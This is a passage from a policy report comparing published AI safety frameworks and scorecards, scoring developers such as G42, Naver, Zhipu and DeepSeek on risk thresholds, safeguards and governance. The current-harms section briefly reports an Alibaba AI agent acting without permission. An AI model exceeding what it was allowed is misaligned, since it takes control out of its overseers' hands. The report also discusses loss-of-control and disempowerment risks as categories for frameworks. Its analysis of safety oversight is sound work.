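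These promises are harder to check than a promise to publish a specific document by a set date. An outsider can confirm that TII has no public framework, but would struggle to confirm that a company has built a suitable internal organisation. The lack of a Chinese list of defaulters therefore does not show that every company complied.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, regarded as a government-backed institute, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025, written with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The framework proposes "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" that give earlier warning, an approach close to the thresholds in the Seoul text. The laboratory never signed the Seoul commitments, so it gets no credit for the framework on a list of signatories. Its example also makes it harder to excuse TII's omission on the grounds that TII is a public institute.

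The Chinese government has also sponsored guidance for the whole industry. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, produced the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the direction of China's internet regulator. The third edition includes principles for grading risks and an appendix on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In the preface, the committee warns that AI systems have begun to show signs of improving themselves and that their development might move beyond human control.

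Despite its title, this document contains the committee's advice to developers in general. The Seoul signatories promised a different kind of framework, which should say what a company will do with its own models. Even if Zhipu followed the committee's guidance closely, it would still need to publish its own framework.

DeepSeek published a safety framework on 3 December 2026, though it had never signed the Seoul commitments. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek sorts its unreleased models into three risk levels and sets out how it assesses and reduces risks and approves releases. It calls the risks "systemic", a term from the EU's AI Act, so it may have written the policy partly with European rules in mind.

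The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek a failing grade five months earlier, when the company had no public framework, so that grade does not reflect the new policy. At least two Chinese developers have now published frameworks for severe risks, but neither is among the three that promised to do so in Seoul.

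## How do the safety frameworks of G42 and Naver compare with those of US labs?

Stelling and colleagues gave G42's written safety framework a score of 24%, higher than those of seven of the nine American companies they rated. Naver's first framework scored 10%, lower than all nine. G42 ranked high mainly because of its rules on decisions and audits. It scored only slightly above the median on identifying, measuring and limiting risk.

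### How does SaferAI score a framework?

SaferAI's 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for and whether it has worked out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which test results would require stronger safeguards. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the company.

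The researchers weighted the criteria within each dimension by how important they judged them. Each criterion can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework does not mention the subject, 25% for a partial answer with few details, and 90% for an excellent and comprehensive one. The steps are large, so rating an answer "moderate" instead of "partial" doubles its score from 25% to 50%.

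One researcher scored identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency. The team published all 780 scores with its reasons and any relevant quotations from the frameworks, so readers can check each score.

The standard is deliberately high. No company reached 50% in any dimension, and a company that matched the highest score on every criterion would get only 54%.

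| Company | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Average without governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 16% |
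| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 17% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 13% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 16% |

The last column is a recalculation from the published scores.

The frameworks date from different times. Naver (2024) dates its first version to 17 June 2024, less than a month after the Seoul summit. G42 launched its framework in February 2025, as Cabral (2025) reported in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*. Meta published its own the same month. The researchers rated OpenAI's version from April 2025, Anthropic's from May, xAI's from August and Google DeepMind's from September. Naver's low score is therefore partly due to its framework's early date,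 because the other companies had more examples to learn from.

### Where does G42's third place come from?

G42 scores 38% for governance, second only to Anthropic's 49%. If governance is excluded, G42 averages just under 20% and falls to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. OpenAI overtakes Anthropic for first place, and Naver drops below Cohere to last.

Still, G42 would keep third place if governance counted for somewhat less than the quarter of the total that SaferAI gives it. If the other three dimensions share the rest equally, G42 stays ahead of Meta as long as governance counts for more than about 14%. At half of SaferAI's weight for governance, the two companies would be roughly level.

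Governance may also be the easiest dimension for a smaller developer to do well in. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and auditors, so a company can copy these arrangements without new research. By contrast, nobody yet has an established way to decide how much risk from an advanced AI model is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that the gap between the typical company and the best available practice was largest in governance, which suggests that many US labs could improve their scores by adopting rules that already exist elsewhere.

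### When is a model too dangerous?

G42 sets thresholds for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or helps design new weapons that could do substantially more damage.

Amazon's threshold is similar but also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it by giving a non-expert enough help to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon, beyond what other public research or tools offer. G42's threshold for biology seems easier to cross, because it does not require the person to deploy the weapon and makes no comparison with other tools.

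Neither G42 nor Naver gives a numerical threshold for dangerous abilities. G42 plans to start with public biology tests such as LAB-Bench, but does not state which score would cause concern. If these tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, G42 will run more demanding ones. It suggests experiments in which people attempt realistic but safe laboratory work with and without a model's help. It may also test models in Arabic or Hindi if it built them for those languages.

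A separate rule could spare G42 much of this work. If its model scores lower on relevant public tests than another developer's model that was found to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below the threshold too. This is sensible for a company that trails the leading labs, but G42 then depends on another developer's evaluation, and general test scores might miss a dangerous skill in a specialised model.

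Naver's first framework sets a threshold for when to test a model, but no clear threshold for which results would be unacceptable. It sorts AI systems into three levels and focuses on the middle one, "frontier AI", meaning the most capable systems available now or soon. According to CLOVA (2024), the website of Naver's AI brand, the company aims to evaluate these systems every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold, and suggests using computing power as a guide to performance.

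Naver scored 90% for this schedule, compared with 100% for Anthropic and 50% for G42, which promises reports at least every six months. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Naver therefore committed more clearly than most US labs to keep testing, but it did not make clear how it would respond to a bad result.

The two risk categories in Naver's first framework were misuse and "severe disempowerment of the human species", meaning people losing control of AI systems. G42 lists autonomous operation only as a capability its framework may cover in future. Stelling and colleagues found no plans in G42's framework for showing that a model with dangerous abilities would not cause harm on its own. Most of the US frameworks are also weak here, and the median score for such plans was 6%.

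### What safeguards would follow?

When a G42 model reaches either threshold, the company must have safeguards strong enough that even a determined user cannot reliably get weapons advice from it or use it to automate powerful cyberattacks. The measures G42 lists include software that screens requests and answers in real time, later reviews of stored conversations, and a gradual release that begins with trusted users.

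In the version of its framework that SaferAI rated, Anthropic set a comparable standard for its more dangerous models. Under it, people with realistic resources should be highly unlikely to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". A model could therefore meet Anthropic's standard while giving dangerous advice if other tools already give equally useful advice, an exception that G42's standard doesn't have.

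Both companies scored 50% for these standards. Neither they nor any other company set a measurable target, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass the safeguards. G42's standard covers advice on chemical and nuclear weapons, but its thresholds cover only biological and cyber abilities, so a model that could help only with a chemical weapon would not require these safeguards.

G42's highest safeguards score was 90%, for stating how secure its models must be against theft. Its thresholds trigger the second of its four security levels, at which even state-sponsored attackers should be highly unlikely to obtain the model's parameters. OpenAI scored 10% on the same criterion because it did not state what level of security would be enough.

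The mark seems generous. G42's third level is meant to withstand determined attempts, supported by state programmes, to steal a model's parameters or important algorithms. The fourth and supposedly highest level has nearly the same aim but leaves out the algorithms, and G42 has not yet decided which measures it requires.

US companies scored higher on security measures. Amazon scored 74% for nearly three pages on security, including the encryption standards it uses. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 40% and G42 34%. Naver scored zero because it described no measures against theft and did not link the few other safeguards it mentioned to particular risks.

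The three companies also differ in their commitments to halt development or release. G42 must restrict a model's release if it cannot provide the required safeguards against misuse, and pause further development if it cannot provide the required security. The rated version of Anthropic's framework also committed the company to pause, but allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had developed similar abilities without equivalent protection. Naver's procedure for deciding whether to proceed scored 50%, but its results are hard for outsiders to predict because it lacked defined thresholds.

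### Who makes the decision?

G42 assigns oversight of its most advanced models to a Frontier AI Governance Board. According to its press release about the framework, the board's four members are all company executives. Two of them lead its work on responsible AI, one runs technology risk and the fourth is the company's top lawyer. They review risk assessments and safety procedures. They can also propose changes to the framework, but a committee of senior executives must approve those changes.

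Anthropic gave the final decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy. It also committed to sharing safety reports with its board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. G42 divides responsibility among four people, all from its management.

Naver's clause is stronger than G42's in that it gives the final decision on certain risks to the board of directors or the board's risk management committee. This earned Naver 90% for board oversight, a score only OpenAI matched, while G42 scored zero. G42's score matters because the head of Mubadala, its state shareholder, sits on its board. G42's framework does not explain what the directors would do if the executives disagreed about a dangerous model.

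G42 and Anthropic both scored 90% for sharing information with governments and other companies. G42 promises more detailed information to the UAE government, and Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection. G42's promise is a weaker outside check than Anthropic's because the state owns part of G42.

The public would learn less from G42 than from Anthropic. G42 scored 21% for sharing test results, compared with 77% for Anthropic and 64% for OpenAI. G42's detailed reports go to its executives, while its public model cards need only include intended uses, safety practices and results on public tests. Even a company with a relatively good framework can therefore publish too little for outsiders to judge whether it followed that framework.

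### Did SaferAI's involvement affect G42's score?

SaferAI discloses that it contributed to G42's framework, and G42 names METR as a collaborator. Neither SaferAI's assessment of the framework nor METR's finding that it contains the main elements of the Seoul promise is therefore fully independent.

SaferAI's researchers might be generous to G42's framework because their own organisation helped to write it. SaferAI may also have advised G42 to include the same things that it later rewarded, which would give G42 an advantage even if the researchers applied every criterion fairly. Publishing the reasons for each score helps with the first problem but not the second.

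Two of G42's highest governance scores are for audits. Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% for external audits, based on its promise of annual audits "to verify compliance with the Framework". Anthropic received 75% for promising roughly annual outside reviews, which the researchers objected covered only procedures. G42's audits also check compliance. G42 used almost the same wording for internal audits but got 25%, because a company can comply with a policy whose safeguards do not work.

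There are reasons to score the two kinds of audit differently. The criterion on external audits explicitly gives credit for checks of whether a company follows its framework. G42 also promised an annual external review of whether the framework is adequate, which the researchers quote under a different criterion. But in the quoted clauses, G42 does not name an auditor or promise the auditor independence and enough access, both of which the criterion treats as part of a good audit. A score of 75%, the same as Anthropic's, would be easier to defend.

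G42 also received 90% for having a management risk committee that meets regularly. The Governance Board is clearly a dedicated committee, and no other company scored above 25%. However, the quoted text sets no meeting schedule, and although the six-monthly test reports suggest that the board must meet sometimes, they do not show how often. The criterion also describes a body that makes decisions about risk, and the quoted text leaves unclear whether the board can stop a release by itself. Again, 75% seems more reasonable.

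A third score has a more serious problem. G42 received 50% for having outsiders validate its risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI system could cause harm. The outsiders were METR and SaferAI, so SaferAI gave G42 credit for working with SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues also write that G42's framework does not describe any risk modelling. METR and SaferAI helped G42 choose which dangerous abilities to monitor, which is worthwhile but is not the validation the criterion requires. A score of 10% would be more consistent.

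The researchers sometimes scored G42 harshly. They gave it 25% for its commitment to pause development, but gave xAI 50% for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. This is hard to reconcile with SaferAI's rule that firm commitments should score higher than optional ones. The researchers faulted G42 for not explaining how it would pause development or withdraw a released model, but OpenAI also did not cover withdrawal and received 50%.

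| Criterion | G42's published score | Alternative score | Effect on G42's total, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External audits | 90% | 75% | −0.4 |
| Management risk committee | 90% | 75% | −0.2 |
| Outside validation of risk models | 50% | 10% | −0.8 |
| Commitment to pause | 25% | 50% | +0.8 |

Together, these changes would lower G42's total from about 24.2% to 23.6%, and it would still rank third. Cutting both governance scores to 25% and changing nothing else would bring G42 roughly level with Meta. Generous marking of these criteria therefore does not explain G42's position.

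G42 also received zeros for board oversight, risk culture and naming the people responsible for particular risks. SaferAI could easily have included a few sentences on each if it had wanted the framework to do well in its own ratings. The conflict of interest is still a good reason to have someone outside SaferAI rescore G42, especially since all the reviewers co-wrote the same paper.

### Which developers escape a low score?

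SaferAI leaves out developers that have not published a framework. Cohere's score of 8% therefore looks worse than TII's or Mistral's lack of a score, even though Cohere published a document that people can criticise. This gives developers with weak frameworks a reason not to publish them.

SaferAI counts only commitments in a published framework, so companies without one could fairly be given a zero, unlike in the Index. If the eight signatories that had published no framework for severe risks were given zeros, the median would fall from 18% to about 10.5%, and Naver would rank eleventh of twenty instead of eleventh of twelve.

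G42's score of 24% also does not show that state-backed developers write better frameworks than US labs, because TII and Zhipu would each score zero under the same rule. SaferAI did not rate Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, and scoring it would make the comparison less dependent on G42, which SaferAI advised.

### Do the companies follow their frameworks?

A high score shows that a company has described a process, but it may be weak evidence that the process works or that the company uses it. A company can get credit for a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

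xAI shows how far a document can drift from events. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with cyber abilities above those thresholds, then published a final framework in August that no longer included them. The final document alone would not show readers that this had happened.

G42 may have found it easier than Anthropic and OpenAI to make firm promises because it is less likely to have to keep them soon. Companies outside the five leading American developers achieved the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from them, but also that smaller developers may face less pressure to carry out ambitious commitments. As long as G42's models trail those of other labs, the company can presume they are below its thresholds and may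 never need its strictest safeguards.

G42 set a timetable that outsiders can partly check. It planned to establish its governance structures in the first six months, expand its safeguards and testing in the next six, and then keep improving them with outside help. Counting from February 2025, the last phase began in February 2026, about when the first annual audit and transparency report were due. G42 promised in its press release that the transparency report would include risk assessments, but the quoted clause in the framework covers only G42's approach and "key insights". A report with test results would be much better evidence of G42's practice than another version of the framework.

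Naver replaced its framework in 2026, so SaferAI's 10% rating no longer applies to its policy. In *ASF 2.0*, Naver cites South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, as one reason for the change. The new framework focuses on AI services instead of individual models. Edaily, a South Korean business news outlet, connects this to Naver's strategy of adding AI to its search, shopping and other services, and reports that the evaluation criteria now include context as well as performance.

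The change makes sense for a company whose customers mostly use AI through a search page or an online shop, because the same model may be harmless in one service and risky in another. But the Seoul commitments concern the most capable models and require thresholds for severe risks, which a policy on everyday services could easily neglect. Naver's regular tests of frontier models were among the best parts of its old framework. If it has dropped them, the new version could be more useful to its customers but weaker on the risks it promised in Seoul to address.

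## What do other scorecards add?

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index adds evidence about harm and company conduct, but Zhipu is the only developer it grades that reportedly has a state stake. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how much of a model its developer has released, includes public developers such as TII and the Apertus project. Reports to the OECD and summaries required by EU law also cover public bodies, but contain no ratings.

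### How does the AI Safety Index set its grades?

The July 2026 edition is the fourth since 2024. Its 37 indicators are headings under which the Future of Life Institute collects evidence about every company, not yes-or-no questions.

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers consider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing, bug bounties |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmark results, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
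| Safety frameworks | 4 | The same four dimensions as SaferAI's ratings |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, voluntary agreements, incident reports, positions on regulation |

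The evidence comes from public documents, news reports and a survey of 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Five of the nine companies, including Zhipu, answered the survey. Answering also helps a company directly, because participation is one of the ten indicators for information sharing.

The seven reviewers include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, using written descriptions of each grade. In governance, for example, a C means basic accountability that is unclear or inconsistently applied, and an F means no credible accountability. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

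The numerical scores are a better guide than the final letter grades, which seem to be rounded down. A B- is worth 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+. OpenAI's 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute gives it a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text. xAI failed with 0.65, but a D- required only 0.7.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. A less worried panel might have given higher grades but would have been less likely to change the top three, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind beat every other company in all six domains.

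### What did the companies score?

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
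| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, the four companies from outside the United States, all failed risk assessment, the domain that depends most on model cards. The institute found no details of biological or chemical risk tests from any of them. By contrast, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 compares the model's answers on laboratory procedures with those of 19 people with PhDs, and Google DeepMind reported early results from an outside laboratory trial.

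Zhipu published one relevant result, a score of 43.2% for its GLM-5 model on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in real software. Anthropic uses the same test to assess cyber risks, but Zhipu presented its score as a measure of ability and drew no conclusions about risk from it.

The Chinese companies did much better on current harms. Zhipu and Alibaba each got a C-, above Meta and xAI. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of children, and Meta over its record on child safety. They found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected and credited it for its proper handling of an AI agent that had acted without permission. Without this domain, Zhipu and xAI would both score about 0.7.

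Zhipu and Alibaba each got a D- for safety frameworks despite not having one, partly because reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral, which also had no framework, both got an F.

### How have the Chinese companies' grades changed?

Zhipu's and DeepSeek's scores rose between July and December 2025 and then fell, but in July 2026 both were still above their first results in the table.

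| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhipu | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |

The July 2025 figures come from the Future of Life Institute's earlier scorecard, and its latest summary lists the December grades.

Lower governance grades account for part of the recent fall. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave every company at least a D for governance. By July 2026 Zhipu and DeepSeek each had an F, but this does not show that either company had become worse run. Reviewers disagreed about how to grade companies with little evidence. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

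The institute had also added a reviewer and the indicators on serious incidents and military use. OpenAI and xAI dropped a grade over the same period, so the decline was not limited to Chinese companies. A one-grade change between editions is weak evidence that a company's safety practices have changed.

### Does Chinese law earn companies credit?

The Future of Life Institute lets its reviewers decide whether companies get credit for Chinese law. For each domain, it gives them a summary of China's binding laws, local rules, voluntary standards, drafts and policy guidance. It does the same for the EU Code of Practice and laws in California, New York and Illinois. None of these summaries sets a minimum grade or a fixed number of points.

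The institute added the Chinese material because American companies make voluntary promises more often, while Chinese companies often adapt early to draft rules and official standards. It argues that nobody knows whether a company is more likely to honour its own promise or a government draft, which is a good reason to show reviewers both.

The entries on incident reporting show how hard it is to compare Chinese and US developers, because they cover different things. For Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, the institute lists the same legal duties to remove unlawful AI-generated content, adjust the model where necessary and report to the authorities, but gives no examples of reports the companies made. For OpenAI, it lists nine public reports on misuse since February 2024, although OpenAI told the institute that it has no written policy requiring it to notify an outside body.

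The institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses the most extreme risks. A draft standard from Shanghai mentions biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but its detailed testing requirements cover only cyberattacks. Reviewers therefore don't seem to have overlooked a mandatory Chinese testing system when they gave the failing grades for risk assessment.

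The three companies operate under the same national laws, yet their overall scores range from 0.47 to 0.88. Regulation might explain why all three differ from American labs, but not why Zhipu scored almost twice as high as DeepSeek.

### Do weaker pause promises lower the grades?

Reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pause promises, and judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier promises. OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if competitors behave differently.

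This criticism is hard to see in the grades. No company's safety framework got more than a C+ in December 2025. Anthropic then replaced its promise to pause unilaterally, and in July 2026 its framework received a B-. Reviewers still valued its detailed thresholds, the executive responsible for the policy and its plans for outside review. Because a domain grade combines many features, it can rise even when a company abandons one of its most important commitments.

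### Which state-backed developers are missing?

The AI Safety Index omits TII, G42, Naver, Apertus and Shanghai AI Laboratory, probably because of its selection rules. The institute does not discuss these developers individually, but it mainly chooses companies with the most capable models, based on their rankings on the public leaderboard Arena on 11 April 2026 and on whether the company is still investing in new frontier models.

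The institute also includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. This rule probably helped Mistral, but it doesn't help G42 because three Chinese companies already represent Asia. DeepSeek had fallen out of the leaderboard's top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing in very advanced AI.

The AI Safety Index chooses companies by capability, which makes sense for an index concerned with catastrophic risk. As a result, it is unlikely to grade a government institute until that institute builds a leading model, no matter how poorly it documents its current models.

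### How open are models from public developers?

The European Open Source AI Index covers companies, universities and government institutes. According to the index, a small team based at Radboud University in the Netherlands maintains it, and one reason for including a model is that its developer describes it as open. Closed models such as Claude are therefore absent.

The team rates openness by degree. It considers whether people can obtain the training data, weights and code, and under what licence. It also looks for documentation such as research papers, model cards and datasheets on the training data.

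The European Open Source AI Index listed more than 120 models in August 2026, apparently from most to least open. Proton's Lumo, which the team had called the least open assistant it had ever added, comes last. The positions below are counted from that list.

| Position | Model | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Apertus | Swiss public institutions |
| 4 | OLMo | Ai2, an American nonprofit |
| 61 | GPT OSS | OpenAI |
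| 66 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek |
| 70 | Intern-S1 | Shanghai AI Laboratory, a public body (provisional) |
| 71 | Granite | IBM |
| 84 | Falcon | TII, run by the Abu Dhabi government |
| 86 | Llama 4 | Meta |
| 88 | GLM | Zhipu, part-owned by state funds (provisional) |
| 109 | Jais | G42, part-owned by a state fund |
| 118 | Qwen | Alibaba |

Small differences in position probably mean little. Long stretches of the list are in reverse alphabetical order, including one that ends with Gemma, Falcon and Bielik, which suggests that many models are tied. Falcon and Llama 4 are therefore close in openness, even if their scores differ.

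Public ownership does not predict openness well. Apertus is near the top, while Falcon is in the lower half, alongside models from Google and Meta. American models vary just as much, from OLMo in fourth place to xAI's Grok 2 in second-to-last. Apertus and OLMo both come from research organisations whose main business is not selling AI products, which might explain their openness better than nationality or state control.

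IBM's position also shows how much a rating depends on the definition of transparency. The company scored 95 in the Transparency Index, but its Granite model ranks only 71st here. Stanford's researchers give points for describing training data, while the Radboud team also looks at whether people can obtain it. The two scorecards rated different versions of Granite, but that probably matters less than the difference in criteria.

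None of this measures safety. A high ranking means outsiders have more material for studying a model, not that anyone has tested it for dangerous abilities. People can also remove safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

Liesenfeld (2025), a co-founder of the openness index, argues that Mistral Large 3 cannot be properly evaluated without documented training data. This is too strong for safety tests, because anyone with the weights can check whether a model will give dangerous advice. But without the data, outsiders cannot easily check whether the model learned the test questions during training.

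### Who has filed a Hiroshima report?

Organisations can also describe their risk management in reports that the OECD publishes under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), which the G7 launched in 2023. The first version of the reporting framework had 39 questions, on subjects from risk tests to the labelling of AI-generated content (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2026). The OECD introduced a second version in May 2026, with different questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that use AI (OECD, 2026).

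As of 19 November 2026, the OECD listed no reports from TII, G42, Zhipu, Naver or the main institutions behind Apertus. NTT, a Japanese telecommunications group that makes its own language models, reported in April 2025 and again in 2026. The Japanese government is generally understood to be NTT's largest shareholder, so NTT provisionally counts as a part-owned state-backed developer. RATP, the state-owned Paris transport operator, also filed a report, but AI is not its main business.

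In May 2026, the OECD's list of pledges to report using the new version included two other French organisations, Mistral and the CEA (a public research body). Neither had a published report by 19 November.

Bogen and colleagues explain that to file a report, an organisation must come from a member of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or from a jurisdiction that has adopted the OECD's AI principles. The Future of Life Institute notes beside the missing Chinese reports that the companies are not based in a G7 country, but that does not rule them out, since organisations from South Korea, Israel, India and Romania have filed. Chinese companies may still be ineligible because China is not an OECD member. Switzerland and South Korea are members, so the Apertus institutions and Naver could have filed.

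Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all reported in the first round, while Meta and xAI had not filed by June 2026. Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) lists Microsoft's report at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30, Google's at 28 and Anthropic's at 10. Anthropic has the best overall grade in the AI Safety Index, so a short report is not a sign of poor safety practices.

The reports describe how an organisation says it manages risk, but they are weak evidence about particular models. Of the first 24 reports, 13 described practices across the whole organisation and only one focused mainly on specific models. The OECD also publishes reports without checking their content. NTT's reports therefore show that a partly state-owned developer was willing to answer public questions, but not that its models are safe.

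### What will EU training-data summaries show?

The training-data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires may eventually allow a more direct comparison of public and private developers. The rule has applied to new general-purpose models, including open ones, since August 2025. The Act covers public authorities and agencies as well as companies, so being a government institute would not by itself exempt TII.

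Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before the rule took effect. These include OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, but not Apertus, which came out in September 2025. The Act exempts models made solely for scientific research, but probably not a university model released for general use.

The official template covers public datasets, licensed data, material collected from websites, user data and synthetic (AI-generated) data. Developers must name the web domains that supplied the most content. If TII and OpenAI both completed the template for new models, readers could compare the models' data sources by category.

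The summaries include neither a score nor the data itself. They also leave out what a model can do and how its developer tested it. A developer could accurately list every major data source without having checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

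## How far can the scores be trusted?

The Index reliably separates companies that publish a lot from companies that publish little, but it cannot rank companies that are only a few points apart. The American lead over Chinese companies is even less reliable, because it disappears when the comparison covers only companies whose reports the researchers compiled.

### Do two scorers give the same points?

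The two researchers who scored each company for the Index agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 judgements, according to Wan and colleagues, up from 85.3% in 2024 and 85.2% in 2023. Some agreement would be expected by chance. Companies received 41% of the available points, and two scorers awarding points at random at that rate would agree on about 52% of judgements. They would both award a point 17% of the time and both withhold it 35% of the time.

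Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.894 − 0.517) ÷ (1 − 0.517), or about 0.78. The scorers disagreed on 138 judgements, compared with about 627 expected from random scoring. Under a common rule of thumb, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement.

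The true kappa is probably a little lower. The scorers worked on drafts, before the companies' replies raised the average, so they were awarding closer to 31% of the points. Scorers are more likely to agree by chance at that rate, which lowers kappa to 0.75. Kappa falls to about 0.72 if the calculation uses each company's final rate, because two scorers would easily agree by chance about IBM, which earned nearly every point. Even 0.72 is respectable for judgements about long technical documents. The same calculation with the average final scores gives about 0.68 for 2023 and 0.70 for 2024, so the stricter rules of 2025 may have made the scoring more consistent.

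The scoring disagreements, about 11 per company, still matter for a single company. If the discussion that settled each one could have gone either way, a company's total would typically be off by 1.6 points, and the difference between two companies by 2.3. On this pessimistic assumption, two equally open companies would differ by at least 3 points, OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek, about one time in four. IBM's 23-point lead over Writer is too large to come from scoring noise.

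Agreement also doesn't show that the scorers were right. Both read the same report on a company, so if it omits a document that would have earned a point, both withhold the point and still agree.

### How much did companies' replies change?

The companies' replies changed the total scores much more than the disagreements could have. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, which adds up to 126 points across the 13 companies, nearly a quarter of their final combined total of 529. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the changes to the companies' comments and a small number to making the scoring consistent across companies.

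The average rise is more than three times OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek. Both companies commented on their drafts, but OpenAI had also written its own report, so it had two chances to supply information. A small difference in effort could have reversed their order without any change in how either company normally documents its models.

Alibaba may have lost more at this stage. Of the six companies without their own reports, Wan and colleagues name only Anthropic and DeepSeek as having commented on the draft. If the other four, including Alibaba, gained nothing, the remaining nine gained an average of 14 points each. Alibaba finished six points behind DeepSeek, and some or all of that gap may exist because nobody at Alibaba corrected the draft.

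Replies improve a score when a company points to a document the researchers overlooked, but they make scores harder to compare when only some companies reply. This was less of a problem in the first edition. All ten developers responded and eight contested their scores, according to AI as Normal Technology's *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*.

### Does the order survive a different weighting?

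A topic with 12 indicators counts three times as much toward the total score as a topic with four. Wan and colleagues also publish each company's average across 15 main topics, which gives every topic the same weight.

On that measure, the top four companies and the bottom three stay the same. Meta rises from 31 to 37 and passes DeepSeek, which has 33. Amazon passes Google, 42 to 40. OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek grows from 3 points to about 5, but it depends too much on the weighting to be firm evidence either. The gap between American and Chinese companies hardly changes, at 14 points.

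Some of the paper's group averages are less dependable than its totals. Wan and colleagues write that established technology firms did slightly better than start-ups, with averages of 46.4 and 35.6. But the averages calculated from the published totals are almost the same, at 41.0 and 40.4. The paper's medians match the totals only if Writer, which the paper lists as a start-up, is counted as an established firm. The averages by country, type of report and EU Code signature do match the totals.

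### Is the American lead over China real?

The nine American companies in the Index averaged 43 points and the two Chinese companies averaged 29. The next table compares the Chinese average with the averages of different groups of American companies.

| American companies included | Number | Their average | Chinese average | American lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 9 | 43.0 | 29 | 14.0 |
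| All except IBM | 8 | 36.5 | 29 | 7.5 |
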